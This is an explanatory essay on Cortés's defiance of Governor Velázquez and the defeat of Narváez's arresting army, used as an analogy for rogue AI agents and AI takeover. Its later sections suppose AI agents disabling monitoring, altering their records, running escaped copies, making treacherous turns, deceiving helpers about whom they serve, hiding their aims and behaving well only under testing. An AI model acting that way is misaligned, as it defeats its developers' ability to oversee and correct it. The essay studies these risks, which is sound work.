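# Cortés, Velázquez and Narváez as an analogy for rogue AI agents

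## How did Cortés break with Governor Velázquez?

Hernán Cortés (c. 1485–1547) led the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521. He left Cuba as a subordinate of its governor, Diego Velázquez. Within a year, Velázquez was asking the king to punish Cortés and raising an army against him. A few writers on AI risk, chiefly Daniel Kokotajlo in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), have used the story as a model of a rogue agent. An *agent* is a person or AI system with a task and some freedom in how to do it, and its *principal* is the person or body it is supposed to act for. A *rogue agent* keeps acting after its principal has withdrawn or limited its authority. An *AI takeover* would be one or more AI systems gaining control of a society against the will of its people.

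Whether Cortés fits the definition depends partly on who his principal was, and in 1518 that was already a matter of dispute.

### The chain of authority

The historian J. H. Elliott describes the hierarchy in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, the introductory essay to Anthony Pagden's translation of Cortés's *Letters from Mexico* (1986). The Crown of Castile was at the top, meaning Queen Juana and her son Charles, who became Holy Roman Emperor-elect in June 1519. Diego Colón, the son of Christopher Columbus and hereditary admiral of the Indies, ranked below the Crown. Velázquez governed Cuba only as Colón's deputy, and Cortés commanded his expedition for Velázquez.

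Velázquez was trying to escape this arrangement himself. He wanted to conquer new lands in his own right, which required a licence directly from the Crown. He sent out two expeditions, under Francisco Hernández de Córdoba in 1517 and Juan de Grijalva in 1518. For the second, he got permission from the Hieronymite friars who then governed Hispaniola for the Crown and did not answer to Colón. He also sent two agents to court to ask for the title of *adelantado* of Yucatán, which would carry the right to conquer and settle there. His prospects were good because Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca, the bishop who ran the affairs of the Indies, was an ally and a relation by marriage. When Cortés later appealed to the king over Velázquez's head, he was bypassing his superior much as Velázquez had been bypassing Colón, although Velázquez had asked for permission first.

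Royal officials in the Caribbean saw fault on both sides of the quarrel, not just a rebel defying his lawful superior. In December 1519 Juan Carrillo, prosecutor at the Audiencia of Santo Domingo (the highest court in the Indies), charged both men. He accused Cortés of making war on the Indians without royal licence and of rising against Velázquez, and Velázquez of raising an army against Cortés, also without royal licence. Joaquín García Icazbalceta prints the papers in *Carta de Diego Velázquez al licenciado Figueroa*.

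### The commission and the money

Velázquez issued Cortés's commission on 23 October 1518. *El legalismo de Hernán Cortés como instrumento de su conquista* (Valero Silva, 1965) reproduces the main passages, which cover much more than trade. Cortés was to find and help Grijalva, who had already started home, and to ransom six Christians held captive in Yucatán. He was to explore the coast, ask about gold (and about Amazons and people with the faces of dogs), and take possession of the land with full ceremony. He had to put anything he got by barter into a chest with two or three locks, in the presence of a notary. He had to treat the inhabitants well, and he could judge civil and criminal cases among his own men.

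Cortés had no authority to settle. Elliott explains that Velázquez was still waiting for that right from Spain and could not hand on a power he did not hold. But Velázquez conceded in the commission that nobody could foresee everything, and clause 27 let Cortés meet unexpected emergencies with whatever measures best suited "the service of God and their highnesses". Elliott thinks Cortés secured this clause on purpose, to cover a settlement he already had in mind. It would cover him only until Velázquez received the royal grant and could decide about settlement himself. The claim about Cortés's motive is an inference, drawn largely from what he did next, and no surviving paper of 1518 sets out such a plan.

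Velázquez and Cortés both put money into the fleet. Cortés used his own estate and loans from friends, and Valero Silva describes several investing partners. How much each man had paid later became a legal issue. In October 1520 an agent of Cortés put 42 questions to witnesses in Mexico, designed to prove that Cortés had borne the cost. According to the questionnaire, Cortés fed the soldiers and crews in every port and bought or hired several of the ships. Velázquez, by the same account, lent him 2,000 pesos of smelted gold only against a pledge of 3,000 pesos unsmelted, and the goods Velázquez put aboard were sold to the soldiers at very high prices. The witnesses agreed with all of it, but many of them held office in towns Cortés had founded, and the agent explained that the receipts had gone missing in the retreat from the Aztec capital. Velázquez wrote that he had supplied the fleet with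 everything it needed. Given these conflicting claims, it is safest to treat the expedition as a joint venture with Cortés and Velázquez as its chief partners.

### Two departures

Velázquez had some reason to distrust Cortés, who had once been jailed in Cuba for breaking a promise to marry Catalina Xuárez, a woman connected to the governor. The scale of Cortés's preparations also alarmed him. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Hernán Cortés*, an article on a military history blog and so a weak source, Cortés gathered seven ships and more than 300 volunteers within weeks. Velázquez decided to give the command to Luis de Medina instead, and when Cortés heard of this, he sailed from Santiago on 18 November 1518.

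He remained within Velázquez's reach for roughly another three months, working west along the Cuban coast to collect food, horses and men, and left the island only in February 1519. (The 1520 questionnaire gives 23 October and 23 February for the two departures. The first looks like a slip, because it is the date of the commission.) He stayed more than a month at the town of Trinidad and then went on to Havana, with some 400 men to feed besides the sailors. He bought pigs and cassava bread from settlers, from royal estates and from the bishop's agent. He even bought 200 loads of bread from a farm Velázquez owned near Havana, while more than a hundred of his men waited for him on another of the governor's properties.

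According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition who wrote his memoirs decades later, Velázquez ordered his officials first at Trinidad and then at Havana to stop the fleet. Neither did so, and the one at Havana said that Cortés had too many soldiers with him. Rinke (2020), in *La situación política de Hernán Cortés hasta la derrota de Narváez*, likewise treats the sailing of February 1519 as an act of disobedience for which Cortés could expect to be hanged if he came back without royal favour.

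Velázquez's own account casts some doubt on the story that he tried to recall Cortés. In a letter of 17 November 1519 to a judge in Santo Domingo, which García Icazbalceta prints, he wrote that he had chosen Cortés over men of higher rank because he had long thought of him as a servant and friend. He said he had then waited seven months for news, and was loading three more ships with supplies for Cortés when he learned of the betrayal. The letter does not mention a recall. Velázquez wanted the king to punish Cortés, and a defied order would have been his best evidence, so the omission is some evidence that he never gave one. But he may not have wanted to reveal that his own officials had let the fleet go. He probably did try to revoke Cortés's command, but the details come from later narratives.

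The case against Cortés does not depend on it. The commission withheld the power to settle, and he was about to settle.

### The founding of Veracruz

Cortés anchored at San Juan de Ulúa, on the Gulf coast of Mexico, on 21 April 1519. A strong party in his company, led by Francisco de Montejo and Juan Velázquez de León, was loyal to the governor. In Elliott's account, which follows Bernal Díaz, Cortés provoked the governor's men into demanding a return to Cuba and seemed ready to agree. The rank and file had been promised gold and land and now stood to lose both, so they clamoured to stay, and Cortés let them persuade him.

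Cortés still needed a legal ground for ignoring his orders, and he found one in the *Siete Partidas*, the thirteenth-century Castilian law code. It allowed laws to be set aside if all the good men of the land demanded it. The only Spaniards on that coast who could make such a demand were his own soldiers, who declared themselves a municipality, the Villa Rica de la Vera Cruz. Its magistrates and councillors were Cortés's supporters and owed their posts to him. The council examined Velázquez's instructions and treated them as expired, so any authority Cortés held under them lapsed too. It then appointed him chief justice and captain general in the name of Juana and Charles, which left no superior between him and the king.

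Pastor Llaneza points out in *En torno a la colectivización del relato de la Conquista de México* that disobeying a royal representative could carry the death penalty. Cortés therefore made the decision to settle look like the community's, so that his rebellion could pass for obedience to its will. A petition to the council dated 20 June survives with 344 signatures still on it, and everyone who signed shared the risk.

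The argument weakened on 1 July, when a ship under Francisco de Saucedo arrived with word that the Crown had made Velázquez *adelantado*, with the right to conquer and settle. Elliott dates the decree to 13 November 1518, five days before the usual date for Cortés's flight from Santiago. Pastor Llaneza adds that officials did not issue the documents until May 1519, so nobody in Cuba could have known of them before June. When Cortés founded his town, Velázquez's rights were still uncertain as far as anyone on the coast could tell, but Cortés knew of them before he took his next step.

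### The appeal to the Crown

On 26 July 1519 two representatives of the new town sailed for Spain, with instructions to avoid Cuba. They were Alonso Hernández Portocarrero, a friend of Cortés, and Montejo, the former leader of the governor's party, whom Cortés had won over. They carried the royal fifth of the booty, as the law required, as well as all the gold and jewels that the Aztec ruler Moctezuma had sent to Cortés. They also carried private papers, including powers of attorney and instructions for the people who would act for Cortés in Spain as if he were there himself (Martínez Martínez, 2021, *La defensa de Cortés ante las acusaciones de Diego Velázquez*).

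The chief document was a letter from the town council to Juana and Charles. Its first sentence, as printed in Cortés's *Cartas de relación* (2017), called Velázquez the admiral's lieutenant in Cuba, the lowest accurate title available. The councillors then asked the monarchs to grant him nothing in Mexico and to revoke anything already granted. They wrote as though they did not know about the grant, although Cortés had learned of it from Saucedo.

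Montejo stopped in Cuba after all, to take on food at his estate, and showed the treasure to his steward, who told Velázquez. The governor's ships gave chase, but the pilot escaped by an unfamiliar route through the Bahamas. At Seville in November, Velázquez's chaplain persuaded the customs officials to impound the ship and the gold. The envoys and Cortés's father, Martín, crossed Spain without the gold and caught up with Charles near Valladolid in March 1520. Fonseca wanted Cortés declared a rebel. Charles refused to go that far and put off his decision. In May he ordered the officials in Seville to return the envoys' money. By then the treasure had reached him and caused a sensation.

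### How far to trust the letters

Most of what we know about the founding of Veracruz comes from people who stood to gain from a particular version of it. Fitch (2004), in *Cortés Defends His Decision to Conquer Mexico*, attributes the town's letter to the Crown to a committee of loyal men, while Elliott thinks Cortés dictated most of it. A separate first letter from Cortés himself is lost, if he ever wrote one. Whoever composed the town's letter, it is a one-sided defence. The writers did not mention that Grijalva had already claimed the land for Velázquez. They also told the Crown that Velázquez had wanted only to barter, which Valero Silva shows to be false from the text of the commission.

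The later letters have the same purpose. Cortés wrote the second in the autumn of 1520, just after losing the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, to a revolt. In that letter, Moctezuma willingly gives his empire to Charles. Elliott finds parts of Moctezuma's speeches too Christian to be believable and notes how useful they were to Cortés. If the land already belonged to Charles by a lawful gift, Velázquez, Colón and the Audiencia had no authority over it, and Cortés could blame the revolt on the army Velázquez had sent.

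Bernal Díaz's account is a partial check on the official version. He was there, and he casts doubt on its most important point. In the town's letter the soldiers press a reluctant captain, whereas Díaz shows Cortés arranging to be pressed. But Díaz was one of those soldiers, had his own services to advertise, and wrote long afterwards. The papers from Velázquez's side are not clearly more reliable. Pastor Llaneza argues that Cortés imposed a single account on his company, whose members repeated it because any variation endangered their rewards, and she finds Velázquez doing the same. When a judge named Alonso de Zuazo questioned witnesses against Cortés, their answers were so uniform that he broke off the examination.

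The firmest facts, supported by both camps' papers, are that Cortés went beyond his commission, took the men and ships with him, and sent the gold to Spain instead of Cuba. It is much harder to say how spontaneous the soldiers were or how early Cortés planned the break.

### Conspirators and ships

An appeal to the king would take a year or more, and meanwhile Cortés had to keep his company from undoing it. Some of Velázquez's friends plotted to tell him about the treasure ship so that he could intercept it. Cortés discovered the plot, arrested those involved, and had Juan Escudero and Diego Cermeño executed. Pastor Llaneza describes bribes to the governor's supporters as well as spying and punishments. Montejo's change of sides had already shown that giving a leading opponent an office might be more useful than imprisoning him.

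Then he disabled the ships by scuttling or beaching them. The usual explanation is that he wanted to rule out retreat. Elliott connects the decision with the plot, because Cortés had already cut his legal tie to Cuba and, without ships, no one could carry news to the governor. The sailors also became soldiers, which mattered in so small a force. On 16 August 1519 the army set off inland.

### The Crown's decision

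In March 1520 Velázquez sent an army about twice the size of Cortés's, under Pánfilo de Narváez, to seize him. Cortés defeated and captured Narváez on 27 May and recruited his troops.

This victory ruined Velázquez but gave Cortés no legal standing. Charles had sailed for Germany a week earlier, leaving Castile in the middle of the Comunero revolt, a rising of its cities against his government, and he was giving Mexico little thought. While Charles was away, Fonseca had the regent, Adrian of Utrecht, commission a royal inspector named Cristóbal de Tapia in 1521 to take over the government of Mexico and, if possible, arrest Cortés. Tapia landed in December, four months after Cortés had retaken Tenochtitlan. Unlike Narváez, he had the Crown's authority, so openly defying him would have wrecked Cortés's strategy of appealing to the king.

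Cortés avoided meeting Cristóbal de Tapia. Representatives of the Spanish towns in Mexico received him at Cempoala on 24 December instead, and used an old Castilian formula by which subjects acknowledged a royal order but declined to carry it out. García Icazbalceta prints the record in *Lo que pasó con Cristóbal de Tapia*. One of the officers present was Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who had testified for Cortés about the money the year before. Cristóbal de Tapia went home, probably with a bribe. According to Rinke, the Audiencia then sided with Cortés and gave him provisional powers until the emperor could decide.

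By that time opinion at court had shifted toward Cortés. Gold was arriving from Mexico, his relatives and agents were lobbying hard (Rinke says both parties paid bribes), and Adrian had removed Fonseca from the lawsuit between Cortés and Velázquez. Charles returned in July 1522 and appointed a tribunal. It left Velázquez free to sue for the money he was owed, but ruled that his investment, even if it exceeded Cortés's, gave him no claim to the credit for the conquest. A decree of 15 October 1522 made Cortés governor and captain general of New Spain. With it the Crown approved, some three and a half years late, a conquest it had licensed Velázquez to make.

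The same day, Charles appointed four royal officials to help Cortés govern and to keep watch on him. They arrived in 1524, around the time one of Cortés's captains rebelled. Cortés had sent the captain, Cristóbal de Olid, to occupy Honduras. Olid stopped in Cuba for reinforcements, and there the dying Velázquez talked him into renouncing Cortés's authority. Cortés threatened to send men to Cuba to arrest the governor. The royal council took this as proof of what he might do with unchecked power, and in November 1525 the emperor appointed a judge to investigate him.

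The judge suspended Cortés from the governorship in 1526. According to *Fiestas Fit for a King* (Hughes, 2023), an audiencia took over his judicial duties in 1527, he received a marquisate and a large hereditary estate as consolation in 1529, and a viceroy arrived in 1535 to govern in the king's name. Cortés kept the title of captain general, which was by then mostly honorary. Elliott argues that he did not resist because he had staked everything on his loyalty to the emperor and had no grounds left for defying him. He returned to Spain in 1540 and died there seven years later without regaining the governorship.

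## How well does Cortés's defiance model an AI escaping its principals?

Kokotajlo wrote about Cortés to dispute a claim about power, and the quarrel with Velázquez was a side matter. His post for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, came out on 29 February 2020. In a comment the next day, he described the view he opposed, which he had heard from the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others. On that view, one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined, so it must either start out roughly as strong as China or the United States or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI might grow that fast through an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process of AI improving AI, but people who hold this view expect such an explosion to happen in many places at once.

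Kokotajlo answered with three counterexamples: Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of global resources, little knowledge of the region, quarrels in its own ranks, and technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. He inferred that a takeover by "a small AI" in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. He added that he was no historian and that the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

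The argument partly works against a strict rule that a takeover requires superior power. Cortés did not start out stronger than the Aztec Empire. But by Kokotajlo's figures, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. He may have needed something close to superior power, which he got from his allies.

### The few lines on the rebellion

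Only two short passages in Kokotajlo's post deal with Cortés's defiance, and neither names Velázquez or Narváez. In a timeline of the conquest, Cortés learns that "the Spanish governor has landed in Mexico" with a force twice the size of his own to arrest him. Kokotajlo adds in brackets that Cortés's expedition was illegal. Later he writes that Cortés invaded in defiance of his superiors and had to defeat the army they sent.

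Velázquez stayed in Cuba and sent Narváez to Mexico. This matters to an argument about agents and principals because Velázquez could reach Cortés, his first agent, only through a second one, and had to depend on that man's judgement too.

In his comment of 1 March 2020, Kokotajlo also called the conquests precedents for "treacherous turns", in which an agent switches from cooperation to open defiance once it is strong enough to succeed. He said that Cortés and Pizarro "were certainly very treacherous", without saying towards whom. If he had Velázquez in mind, the comparison fits fairly well. Velázquez had thought of Cortés as a servant and friend, and by the time he had reason to think otherwise, Cortés had the fleet. But Cortés broke with Velázquez before he was sure to win, when he had a few hundred men, no royal backing and an empire still to conquer.

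Kokotajlo made his one specific point about the arresting force in the same comment. The conquistadors all gained from claiming to represent a powerful state that would soon send more troops. Cortés was lying, since he was insubordinate and the reinforcements were coming to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could similarly tell people that its recommendations benefit everyone and will look obvious in hindsight, and that every AI they build later will recommend the same. They would then have to accept this AI or give up on using AI at all. He noted that the prediction about later AIs might even be true, though not necessarily for the reason given.

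The parallel is loose because Cortés used the authority of a king who had not sent him, while Kokotajlo's AI uses the expected behaviour of other AIs. A closer match would be an AI that kept telling banks and suppliers it was acting for its developer after the developer had disowned it. Like Moctezuma, those banks and suppliers would have no independent way to ask the supposed sender.

A commenter called quanticle offered Robert Clive of the British East India Company as another case. According to the comment, which draws on Nick Robins's history of the Company, Clive had orders to set up a modest trading outpost in Bengal and keep out of local politics. Instead, he conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the ruler's army, who changed sides at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. The Company made £2.5 million from the victory and Clive made £234,000. This account understates Clive's orders, since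 he had gone to Bengal with an armed force to recover Calcutta from Bengal's ruler. The case also differs importantly from Cortés's, because Clive's principal took most of the profit and had every reason to overlook what he had done, while Velázquez lost his venture.

The thread contains little else about the episode. Most of the discussion was about disease, technology, and why the Mexica did not exploit the Spaniards' divisions. One commenter did call Cortés a misaligned and barely competent AI, but cast the human race as the Aztecs. A January 2026 list of historical analogies for thirteen dangers of artificial superintelligence puts Cortés under power asymmetry, as a leader whose modest advantages let him redirect a civilization. He does not appear under its separate heading for hired forces that turn on their employers, which includes the Praetorian Guard, the Janissaries and Russia's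 Wagner Group. Writers on AI have mostly used Cortés to ask what happens to the Mexica. They have largely not made the comparison with Velázquez's position, so it has to rest mostly on the history.

### Where the comparison fits

Velázquez needed someone who could raise money, manage hundreds of armed men and make decisions far from Cuba, but those same abilities meant that Cortés could act without him. Velázquez also could not write orders for every emergency, so clause 27 of the commission left those to Cortés. Anyone who gives an AI agent a broad goal faces the same trade-off, because narrow permissions make the agent less useful, while wide ones leave it to judge what they cover.

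An AI agent told to finish a job could take the instruction as permission to switch off monitoring that slowed it down. Cortés interpreted clause 27 of his instructions about as loosely, and when he disabled his ships he stopped news from reaching the governor. But the agent might not intend to hide anything, whereas Cortés knew he was evading the governor's orders.

The attempt to revoke Cortés's command, if Velázquez made it, shows the difference between withdrawing authority and being able to stop someone. The officials at Trinidad and Havana may have had valid orders, but Cortés had the soldiers. When an AI system runs on its developer's own computers, withdrawing its authority and stopping it can be almost the same act, because the developer can shut down the process. The comparison is much closer once a copy of the system runs on machines the developer does not control. It is also close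 if the developer can still shut the system down but has come to rely on it too heavily to do so. The worrying part of Cortés's story is therefore the three months he spent on the Cuban coast, when he was still in the governor's territory but already too strong for the governor's men to stop.

Distance is a weaker point of resemblance. News of the Crown's grant to Velázquez took more than seven months to reach Cortés. The formula his supporters used against Cristóbal de Tapia suited a government that worked at this pace. In *Ambiguous Authority*, a study of a later dispute in Venezuela, Perri (2017) explains that officials in the Indies often delayed carrying out orders from far away until they had told the sender what trouble the orders would cause.

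A developer can send an AI system a new instruction in a fraction of a second, so slow communication is no excuse for the system to act without orders. But an agent can take thousands of steps before anyone reads a record of the first, and if it can alter the record, its overseers may know as little as the court in Spain did. How much an agent can do before its principal finds out and responds matters more than physical distance, and a fast AI system could do more in that time than Cortés could in Mexico.

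The threat of punishment also gave Cortés a reason to keep going. Suppose he valued success at *S*, failure at *F* and returning to Cuba at *R*, and gave himself a probability *p* of success. Going on was the better bet if *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *R*, which means *p* > (*R* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). If *S* was 100, *F* was 0 and *R* was 40, he needed a better than 40 per cent chance of success. If Velázquez was going to hang him, *R* fell to about *F*, and almost any chance was enough. His debts also gave him a reason to continue, because he could not recover what he had spent on the fleet by going home early.

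This reasoning applies to an AI system only if shutdown or retraining would frustrate its aims, and if those aims extend far enough into the future for an escape to be worthwhile. A system with no aims beyond its current task would gain little from a gamble lasting months. But a system with long-range aims has no reason to stop halfway if its developer deletes every model it catches misbehaving. A credible pardon would raise *R*, but it would also weaken the deterrent against a first offence.

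When Cortés appealed to Charles, he was using a feature of Spanish government that the Crown had reasons to keep. Perri cites the historian John Phelan, who argued that overlapping hierarchies and alternative channels made officials more answerable, because they could not stop reports of their failings from reaching their superiors. A developer might want a similar channel, so that an AI agent could report a customer who tells it to commit fraud.

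Cortés did not wait for an answer, though. He marched inland three weeks after his envoys sailed. Charles ruled in his favour more than a year after Tenochtitlan fell, when a ruling against him would have been very hard to enforce. A rule that an agent may appeal but must stop work until it has a reply would have forbidden the march, but someone on that coast would still have had to enforce it.

### Where it breaks down

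Cortés always professed loyalty to the Crown, and the Crown later approved what he had done. He escaped Velázquez's control by keeping the Crown as his principal, and he gave up the governorship when the Crown took it from him. This weakens the episode as a model of AI takeover, because the AI systems that worry Kokotajlo would ultimately answer to nobody.

The fate of a later rebel suggests that professing loyalty to the king helped Cortés a good deal. Lope de Aguirre renounced the king outright in South America and explained himself to Philip II in a letter of 1561. His men deserted him, all but one of them according to Perri. By analogy, an AI system that openly rejected all human authority might find fewer helpers than one that claimed to serve a higher authority than its developer, such as the law, a government or the good of humanity.

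Perri writes that Cortés's success seemingly persuaded the Crown to absolve him of his insubordination. Other captains could conclude that success would excuse disobedience. AI developers could set a similar precedent if they judged an agent by its results and overlooked how it got them. If the agent learns from reward, training might directly reinforce its disobedience.

The second big difference is that Cortés wanted the same kinds of things as Velázquez: gold, land, titles and a conquest in the king's name. They fell out over who would get them. As far as motive goes, this strengthens the warning. If an agent so like his principal broke away because the prize was large enough, similar aims don't guarantee obedience, and an AI system with different aims would have at least as much reason to break away.

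The comparison is weaker as evidence that a rogue AI would succeed, because Cortés was similar to the people whose support he needed. Charles could accept him as governor because he was a familiar kind of man who would send the royal fifth, and Spanish soldiers could follow him for the usual rewards. An AI with aims that people found strange or threatening would have to hide those aims, or pay its helpers well enough that they did not ask about them.

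Finally, AI developers make their systems, whereas Velázquez chose Cortés from a handful of candidates. He based the choice on personal acquaintance, and had previously jailed Cortés. He could not inspect Cortés's mind, test him in a thousand simulated expeditions to see how often he rebelled, or retrain him afterwards. AI developers can attempt versions of all three, which weakens the warning, though how much depends on the tests. A system that recognises a test may behave well only during it, and training can produce aims that nobody intended.

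By contrast, the analogy may make the problem look easier than it is because AI models can be copied. Cortés was one man, and a fever or a stray arrow could have ended his rebellion at any point. A developer may run many copies of one model at once, and a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. If one copy escaped, destroying it would not solve the problem unless it was the only one.

### Was Cortés typical?

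Kokotajlo anticipated the complaint that he had chosen only successes. In his AI Impacts post he denied that the conquistadors had made many attempts and succeeded in only a few, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He also said that he had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such story from that time, and that he first heard of Afonso the morning he began writing. Finding Afonso supports his case, but he was looking for another success, so the find doesn't show how many similar attempts failed. In a later comment he admitted he vaguely worried that the conquistadors had all been lucky, though he did not think this plausible.

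Whether or not this answer is right about empires, it does not show how often disobedient agents get away with defiance. Measuring that requires counting all the captains who defied their superiors, including those who never got near an empire, and their record is much more mixed.

The early career of Vasco Núñez de Balboa, the first European to reach the Pacific from the American side, resembles that of Cortés. He rose to power in Darién, on the isthmus of Panama, by helping to drive out men with better legal claims, and the Crown then made him interim governor. When the new governor, Pedrarias Dávila, later sent for him, Balboa came back, and Pizarro arrested him on the road. Pedrarias had him beheaded for treason in January 1519, a few weeks before Cortés left Cuba, though the evidence that Balboa was planning to break away is thin. His fate shows why a captain under suspicion might see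 very little value in going home.

Cristóbal de Olid's revolt against Cortés began well but failed. When Cortés sent Francisco de las Casas to Honduras to arrest him, Olid took las Casas prisoner. But Olid let his captives dine with him, and las Casas and another prisoner attacked him with knives and had him executed. Cortés was no better informed as a principal than Velázquez had been. He had meanwhile set out overland with his own army, and learned only towards the end of a ruinous march that Olid was dead.

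The case of Antonio Sedeño, which Perri reconstructs largely from witness statements, is closer to Cortés's in form. Sedeño had a royal contract to conquer Trinidad but took his expedition to the mainland of what is now Venezuela, in search of a rich province called Meta. The Audiencia of Santo Domingo sent Juan de Frías to stop him and send him back. On 19 May 1537 Frías faced Sedeño's much larger party across the Unare River with about 80 men and a staff representing the king's authority. Sedeño claimed royal authority too, under his contract and letters from the empress, then regent. When a crier read out Frías's orders, one of Sedeño's men shouted back a slang phrase meaning "a heap of lies". Sedeño's horsemen then attacked and took Frías prisoner.

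Olid, Sedeño and Cortés all captured the men who came to arrest them. This is some evidence that sending a second armed agent after the first was unreliable at such distances, although three cases chosen for their drama cannot show how often it failed. Capturing the arresting officer did not always bring lasting success. Sedeño died in the interior without finding Meta, which did not exist as he imagined it. Philipp von Hutten, who served the German banking house that held the rights to western Venezuela, surprised what was left of the expedition and took all its weapons before the men were fully awake. But Diego de Losada, who had led Sedeño's men when they seized Frías, later won royal favour and conquered the valley of Caracas.

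## What does the defection of Narváez's army show about stopping a rogue agent?

Velázquez responded to Cortés's disobedience by sending a second, much stronger agent, Narváez, to arrest him. Five weeks after landing in Mexico, Narváez was a prisoner and most of his men were taking orders from Cortés. This is a warning to anyone who plans to stop a rogue agent by sending a stronger one after it, though how serious a warning depends on when and why the men changed sides.

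### The arresting force

Narváez was a relative and favourite of Velázquez who had grown rich in Cuba. He sailed in early March 1520 with 19 ships, but sources disagree about how many men he had. *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala* (Brokmann, 2020) gives 600 to 800 Spaniards, about 1,000 Indigenous people, some 80 horses and 10 or 12 guns. *La derrota de Narváez y la incorporación de sus hombres* (Martínez Martínez, 2020) reports totals of 600, 900 and 1,400 from different sources. Cortés gave a figure of 800 foot soldiers in his *Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V*, and Bernal Díaz gave 1,300. Storms sank six of the ships before Narváez landed on 22 April.

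Narváez had orders to take over the country as captain general and lieutenant governor. Cortés wrote that Narváez also had orders to hang him and several of his companions. That may be true, but Cortés was explaining to the king why he had attacked another Spanish army, so he had a strong reason to make its purpose sound murderous.

The Audiencia of Santo Domingo had sent one of its judges, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, to stop Narváez's fleet from sailing. Velázquez ignored him, so Ayllón went along in the hope of mediating. Once ashore, Narváez arrested the judge and shipped him away. He also founded a town, San Salvador, which according to Brokmann was against his orders. Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent to deal with Cortés, had thus exceeded his instructions too.

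### Letters and gold

Before they fought, each commander tried to win over the other's men. Cortés sent messengers to the coast to learn whose ships had arrived, but Narváez detained them, and Cortés heard nothing for fifteen days. Three Spaniards whom Cortés had sent to look for gold mines joined Narváez voluntarily. In Bernal Díaz's account, they drank his wine and told him that Cortés had cheated his soldiers of their gold. Narváez's camp then sent more than a hundred letters to Veracruz, offering rewards to men who changed sides and threatening the rest.

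Narváez's best prospect for a defector was Juan Velázquez de León, who was his brother-in-law, a relative of the governor, and the commander of about 150 of Cortés's men. A year earlier he had helped lead the governor's faction among Cortés's men. But he forwarded Narváez's letter to Cortés and brought his men to join him. The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo thought that Cortés would have been finished if Velázquez de León had joined Narváez. Oviedo was probably right, since Cortés had only about 250 men when he attacked Narváez.

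Cortés was better at this kind of recruiting. When Narváez sent a priest named Guevara and several companions to demand the surrender of Veracruz, its commander, Gonzalo de Sandoval, had them tied up and carried to Tenochtitlan. Cortés freed them, apologised, showed them the city and gave them gold. They went back to Narváez's camp and recommended making terms. Cortés then sent a friar, Bartolomé de Olmedo, with more gold for Narváez's officers. He had an old friend in the camp, Andrés de Duero, who had helped him get his command in 1518 and now carried messages between the two sides.

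Narváez made this easier by treating his own people badly. Bernal Díaz says Narváez kept all of Moctezuma's presents for himself. Narváez also jailed Sancho de Barahona for suggesting that the country was big enough for both captains. His arrest of Ayllón offended other men in the camp, and some of them went over to Sandoval.

Narváez eventually offered Cortés ships and provisions if he gave up the country, and anyone who wanted to leave with him could take their own belongings. Cortés replied that he would obey a royal order if Narváez showed him one. This was not quite honest, because he had known for ten months that the Crown had given Velázquez the right to conquer and settle. The two agreed to meet with ten men each, but Cortés withdrew, saying he had discovered a plan to kill him there. He then forbade Narváez's men to obey their commander and sent Sandoval to arrest him.

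### The night attack at Cempoala

Narváez had made his headquarters in the main temple of Cempoala, a Totonac city near the coast. Cortés says he marched on it with 250 men, 80 of them under Sandoval, while Brokmann gives 266. Modern accounts that draw on Bernal Díaz add about 200 Chinantec allies armed with long pikes against cavalry. Cortés mentions no Indigenous fighters in the attack, and Brokmann mentions only a few.

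Bernal Díaz recorded the speech Cortés made beforehand, which appears in Fitch's *Cortés Rallies His Small Army to Take Narváez* (2004). Cortés admitted that the enemy had four times as many men, but said that most of them disliked their captain, many were ill, and they would not resist for long, because "we shall procure them more wealth than their Narváez can". He promised 3,000 pesos to the first man to lay hands on Narváez, 2,000 to the second and 1,000 to the third.

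Cortés's men attacked in the rain on the night of 27 May. Narváez had marched out that day to look for them, found nobody and gone back to his quarters. Cortés's scouts caught one of Narváez's two sentries, but the other reached the city half an hour ahead of Cortés's men. According to Cortés, Narváez's men were armed and waiting. In another version, they thought the sentry had mistaken the storm for an army.

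In Bernal Díaz's account, printed in Fitch's *Cortés Defeats Narváez* (2004), Narváez's gunners fired only four shots before the attackers reached them. Sandoval's men fought their way up the temple steps, and a pike put out one of Narváez's eyes. He and about fifty men held out in the building at the top until the attackers set it on fire. Cortés then pointed the captured guns at the remaining positions, and the men there surrendered.

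Cortés reported two dead on his own side, and Bernal Díaz says a single shot killed three. Narváez's lawyer, who had reason to exaggerate, later claimed that fifteen of Narváez's men had died of their wounds and six in the fire. Even if he was right, the losses were tiny for an army of that size.

### How Cortés kept the men

Cortés locked up Narváez and his closest followers and had criers tell the rest to recognise his authority. They swore to obey him as captain general and chief justice, offices his own town council had given him. He promised them a share in the wealth of Tenochtitlan and gave some of them jewels. He also made his own soldiers hand back the weapons and horses they had captured. Martínez Martínez writes that Cortés's veterans could not understand why he honoured men they had just beaten.

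Cortés relied on more than the gratitude of Narváez's men. He gathered Narváez's ships at Veracruz, removed their sails, rudders and rigging, and ran most of them aground, as he had done with his own fleet the year before. He planned to send the newcomers out in two parties of 200, each under a captain he trusted, but recalled everyone when he heard of the revolt in Tenochtitlan.

When Cortés mustered his troops for the march back, he had 500 foot soldiers and 70 horsemen. If that total included the 250 or so men who had attacked Cempoala, only about 320 of Narváez's men had joined the march. The rest had not necessarily refused to go, since Cortés had sent others to Veracruz, but his new army was much smaller than the two old ones combined. Martínez Martínez adds that Velázquez still had supporters among the men who followed Cortés.

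### Why so few of them fought

Only some of Narváez's men joined Cortés secretly before the battle. Most went over after they had lost, when their commander was in chains and Cortés had their weapons. Cortés's gold had mainly bought weak resistance that night, and the rain, the dark and the speed of the attack also contributed to that.

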